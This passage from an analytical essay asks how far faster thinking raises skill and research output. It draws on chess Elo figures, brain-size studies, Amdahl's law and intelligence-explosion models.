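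Grace's check works only if "half the variation" means a correlation of 0.5. If intelligence explained half the variance, the correlation would be 0.71 and the answer about 420 Elo. But *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.24. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Putting 0.24 into Grace's check gives 2 × 0.24 × 300, or 144 Elo, and 0.14 gives 84. These results may be too low, since players vary less in intelligence than the general population does, which weakens the correlation, but both are far below 300.

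The estimate of 30 to 60 Elo for hardware is probably too low as well. It matches old ratings of the engine Rybka running on more processors, and adding processors helps less than adding speed. The engine Komodo's gains from extra time were mostly larger. Making both corrections removes most of the supposed advantage of brains over engines.

Even a perfect correlation between brain size and intelligence would not show how doubling the size of a person's brain would affect their intelligence. No healthy adult has a brain 7 standard deviations larger than average, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Something else may also affect both brain size and intelligence. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, suggested that many differences in intelligence could come from harmful mutations. If a mutation both shrinks a brain and damages its wiring, people with larger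 brains will tend to be cleverer, but enlarging an undamaged brain may do little. Grace compared this to a yard full of rocket cars, some with broken fuel tanks. Fixing a broken car makes it much faster, but does not show how to improve one that already works.

Average brain size differs substantially between the sexes, while average intelligence differs very little or not at all, so intelligence can't depend on volume alone. However, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found evidence that a larger head in infancy causes higher intelligence. The method compares people by gene variants, which are inherited at random, so upbringing should not distort the result. It can still mislead if the same genes affect intelligence by another route. This is a real possibility, because *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci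 and genes* identified 92 genes linked to both brain volume and intelligence. Some causal effect of size is plausible, but its strength is unknown.

Another, simpler problem with using the estimate here is that a larger brain can store more and may do more at each step, so it gains skill as well as any speed. Size and computation had different effects in Neumann and Gros's Connect Four results, where doubling the size of a fully trained network added about 106 Elo, while doubling the computation spent on training added about 66. The chess clock is better evidence than brain size for the value of human speed. By Regan's measure, halving the time on the clock lowers a master's performance by 93 to 144 Elo.

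### Better answers and more answers

A faster chess player can use the extra speed only to find better moves, but outside a game, a faster worker can also get more done. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's example of an emulated human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break. Even if its thesis were no better than a human's, the emulation could write another one the next afternoon.

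If Stockfish 14 ran sixteen times as fast, it could play one game about as well as Stockfish 17, or sixteen games at once as well as it does now. Doubling the speed again would double the number of games but, because of diminishing returns, would add a few dozen Elo to the single game.

One of Felten's commenters raised this point, asking why progress should not count as explosive if machines stop "growing up" and start "growing out". Felten answered that people could already make effectively unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess players, but had little reason to, and that doing so would change human life very little. That is true of chess players but, as the commenter replied, not obviously true of machines that can manage a company or pick stocks. Fogelson and colleagues leave open the separate question of the economic value of doing more tasks with the same amount of thought on each.

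Extra attempts help a faster mind only if it has some chance of success. If it has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then 1,000 attempts give it a 63% chance of finding a solution, provided it can recognise one. If its way of thinking can never reach the solution, only greater skill will help.

### Turning speed into skill

A faster mind can also use its extra time to learn, and so become more skilled before each decision. The chess figures leave this out almost entirely, because an engine given twice as long for a move searches further, but its evaluation function doesn't change during the game.

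For human players, study matters far more than thinking time during a game. Years of practice must explain much of the gap that de Groot saw between Euwe and a strong amateur, which fifteen minutes of thought didn't close. At 1,000 times normal speed, ten years of study take less than four days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI researchers spend the equivalent of a million years on an area of mathematics that is only five years old. A single mind would have to run 200,000 times as fast as normal to do that in five years, though many copies could do it sooner if they pooled what they learned.

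Training can replace search in Hex, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* points out that the gains are regular enough for a developer to predict how much training a given strength will need.

But learning has diminishing returns too, especially when the learner's size is fixed. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, a network of fixed size improved less and less as it approached its limit. The way to reach a high rating with the least compute was to train a larger network and stop long before that point. Alsakka's chess network, also of fixed size, gained only about 34 Elo from each doubling of its training data. A human mind running on faster hardware would still have a brain of fixed size. It might learn everything it could use about chess in a few subjective decades and gain little from the next few thousand. People die or grow old before they reach that limit, so nobody knows where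 it lies.

Learning also requires feedback. A chess program can get it by playing itself, and a mathematician can check a proof, but a doctor has to wait to see whether the patient recovers.

### Work that has to wait

Speed does nothing for the parts of a job that run at their own pace. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

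1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the benefit of speeding up part of a program. In Thorstad's example, only nine tenths of a process can speed up, so the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast, however much that part speeds up.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same calculation to the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that must come in sequence, progress can speed up at most tenfold, which would fit a century into ten years. Fitting it into five would require the chain to be only 5% of the work. The paper argues that adding AI agents can't shorten the chain, because each insight depends on earlier ones.

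That is a good argument against relying on more minds, but a faster mind would also have each insight sooner, which is the same advantage one fast thread has over eight slow ones in a chess search. The bottleneck for a faster mind is whatever happens outside it, such as growing cells, running a machine or waiting for a colleague to reply.

### A mind sped up 1,000 times

Suppose a club player rated 1800 plays one game against a 2800-rated champion but thinks 1,000 times as fast, which is almost exactly ten doublings. The club player's total Elo gain depends on how much the first doubling adds and how quickly the gains shrink. The table starts from Regan's two figures for humans and makes each gain 14% smaller than the one before, which was the average decline for Komodo. For comparison, it also includes two cases in which the gain per doubling stays constant.

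| Gain per doubling | Total gain | Club player's new strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Elo, constant | 500 | 2300 |
| 93 Elo, shrinking by 14% each time | 515 | 2315 |
| 144 Elo, shrinking by 14% each time | 800 | 2600 |
| 100 Elo, constant | 1,000 | 2800 |

The club player would score about 6% against the champion at a rating of 2315, and 50% at 2800. The lower figures are more likely, because rating gaps between humans are larger in slow games, which suggests that weaker players gain less from extra time. On a single decision, thinking 1,000 times faster would turn a club player into a strong master, but probably not into the champion's equal.

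Even this example leaves out learning. If each player has two and a half hours, the club player has the equivalent of 2,500 hours to think, more than a year of full-time work. Anyone who spent a year analysing one game of chess would become a better player, so a curve drawn from ordinary games is bound to underestimate the gain.

A researcher could get the same speed-up for a year. In this example, each project normally takes a year and depends on the results of the last, and the researcher's work is no better than before.

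| Share of the project that is thinking | Projects finished in a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If thinking became a thousand times faster, a pure mathematician who needs nothing from the outside world would do a thousand years of work in one year, while a laboratory scientist who now spends half the year waiting for experiments would do about two, because the experiments would take as long as before.

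If the projects don't depend on each other, the researcher can start a new one while the previous one's experiments run. In the 90% case, the thinking for each project takes about eight hours and the experiments take five weeks. The researcher could plan and analyse about 1,100 projects in a year, but this would need around 110 laboratories working at once, so equipment and money would limit the number of projects.

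The researcher could also think harder about each experiment and so need fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, extra reasoning cut the experimental computing Opus 5.0 needed to reach the same results by a factor of about 1.4, though the true reduction may have been zero. A reduction of that size would raise the 90% case from 10 projects to about 14. Thinking a thousand times more might reduce the computing further, but no one has tested anything close to that.

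Thorstad's other main objection is that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so faster researchers would face it too.

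For one fast mind the effect would usually be small, since a field of 1,000 people does a thousand years of work every year. The effect would matter much more if there were millions of such minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for it in a simple model, where 1,000 times as much research effort produces more than a century of technological progress in a decade. If the pace of progress rises exactly tenfold, each doubling of effort increases it by about 26%. To allow for physical experiments and shortages of capital, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* then assumes that the same progress would take 10,000 times the effort, which lowers the gain to about 19% per doubling.
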